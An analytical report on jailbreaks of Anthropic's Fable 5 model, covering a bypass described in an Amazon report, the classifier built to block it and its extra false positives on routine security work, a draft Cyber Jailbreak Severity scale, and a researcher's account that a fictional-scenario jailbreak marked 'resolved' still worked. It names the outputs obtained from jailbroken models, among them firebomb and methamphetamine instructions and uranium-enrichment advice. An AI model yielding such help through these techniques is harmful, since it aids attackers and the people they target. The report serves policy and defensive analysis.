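Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a test on known or planted flaws can't show whether the technique would get Fable 5 to find a flaw that no other model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but does not describe trying it on harder code. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing group, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The group's detailed results do not appear to be public.

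Anthropic's spokesperson had reserved the word "jailbreak" for dangerous cases, but by June 30, three weeks later, the company was using it more broadly. It described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as "minor", the mildest of its categories. The broader usage is clearer because it lets people agree that a safeguard failed and argue separately about how much the failure mattered.

### The repair

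Although Anthropic considered the bypass minor, it worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% block rate applies only to attempts that use this one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. Suppose that one in ten jailbreak attempts on Fable 5 used the technique and that the old safeguards stopped none of them. Blocking 99% of those attempts would raise the share of all attempts blocked by 9.9 percentage points. The figure doesn't measure how often the other nine in ten succeed. Attackers would also abandon the technique once it stopped working, so the figure would apply to fewer and fewer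 real attempts.

The repair also does little to stop other people from obtaining what Amazon found. When the new classifier blocked a request, Anthropic sent it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked the request, the user might have received much the same help. The classifier is more useful if someone uses the technique on difficult code, where Fable 5's greater ability would matter.

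Blocking the technique also somewhat conflicts with Anthropic's policy of letting Fable 5 find flaws that other models can find. The company cites the US government's position that responsibly disclosing a new vulnerability is nearly always in the national interest. Anthropic presumably blocked the technique anyway because it needed to reassure the government.

The repair caused more false positives during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this routine work is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign models or ones with public weights. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards too sensitive in order to avoid export controls of their own.

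She predicted before the repair that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's admission about false positives supports her prediction. The damage may not be permanent, since Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 did. But that drop covers all of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't show whether this classifier makes fewer mistakes.

### A proposed severity scale

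When the Amazon report appeared, there was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks were urgent or for governments to decide when to step in. Anthropic has since been drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Security teams already use similar labels for ordinary software flaws.

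Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. At a factor of four, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes to find its level.

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
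| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain is about skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill at using language models, so a jailbreak could be very hard to carry out and still help an expert hacker a great deal. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those five.

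The assessor adds up the four scores to get an initial level. People can then raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if combining it with another jailbreak made it much worse. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero gets CJS-0 without further scoring, even if it is public and works every time.

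Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew they had to protect. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so if the same jailbreak produced the same answer today, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would fall to CJS-0. The ban on lowering a rating doesn't prevent this, because each assessment compares the jailbreak with the tools available at the time.

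By the same reasoning, Amazon's findings would probably rate CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could match all of them. The government had responded to them by restricting the models worldwide. A shared scale would have made clear that the two sides first needed to agree on the size of the capability gain, though it might not have ended their disagreement.

The case also shows a weakness in the scale. A zero on capability gain stops the scoring, so an assessor who tests a jailbreak only on easy targets could dismiss one that also works on hard targets. Assessors would need to test hard targets too before giving a zero.

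The comparison with existing tools can also mislead. If a competitor released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, the rating of a Fable 5 jailbreak would fall, even though attackers would be better off overall. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but if every developer used it, each could treat its own failures as harmless because the others had failed too. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model also has an incentive to score them low.

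A jailbreak scores lower if a researcher reports it privately than if they publish it. This might tempt a provider to put off fixing it, even though its discoverability can change overnight. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it could not have rated Pliny's claims about chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic acknowledges that any scoring method will be imperfect. Its published method is still labelled an early draft, and no revised version appears to be public.

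### Reporting channels and the December complaint

Alongside the scale, Anthropic opened a programme where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start work on preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the resulting safeguards so that officials can test them independently.

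A jailbreak is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. A software company can usually correct the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works. A chatbot provider may block the reported prompts while similar ones still work, or fix one model and find the same weakness in the next. When a provider marks a report as "resolved", the researcher may not know which models and variations the provider has checked.

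A dispute of this kind became public on December 5, 2026. In July, Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) had described techniques that got dangerous information out of nearly all major language models. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item that links to his article, reports that he found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market listing, he tried one of them again with exactly the same prompts, and it worked. He says Anthropic did not answer his reports about it.

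The jailbreak he retested is much older than July. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies deal with security flaws, had warned about it in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025). The warning classed the technique as one that relies on fictional scenarios. Anthropic would therefore have had more than a year and a half to deal with it.

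If accurate, the account is a serious criticism of how Anthropic follows up on reports. But it comes from one researcher, through a brief item bylined "newsbot", and Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly. Only one of the two jailbreaks was retested, so the account does not show that both still worked.

It is also unclear which safeguard failed. The seven jailbreaks produced instructions for firebombs and methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium, but iGuRu.gr does not separate Claude's answers from other models'. Anthropic's weapons classifiers should stop serious help with enriching uranium for a bomb. Anthropic might leave firebomb recipes to refusal training, in which case it could say, as it did about Pliny, that its core safeguards had held. That answer probably wouldn't satisfy a researcher who had reported the problem and seen it marked "resolved".

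Anthropic could avoid some of these disputes by telling researchers which models a fix covers and by retesting old jailbreaks on each new model, as OpenAI does. Replaying the exact prompts from a report takes little work and would have caught a failure like the one Kuszmar describes.
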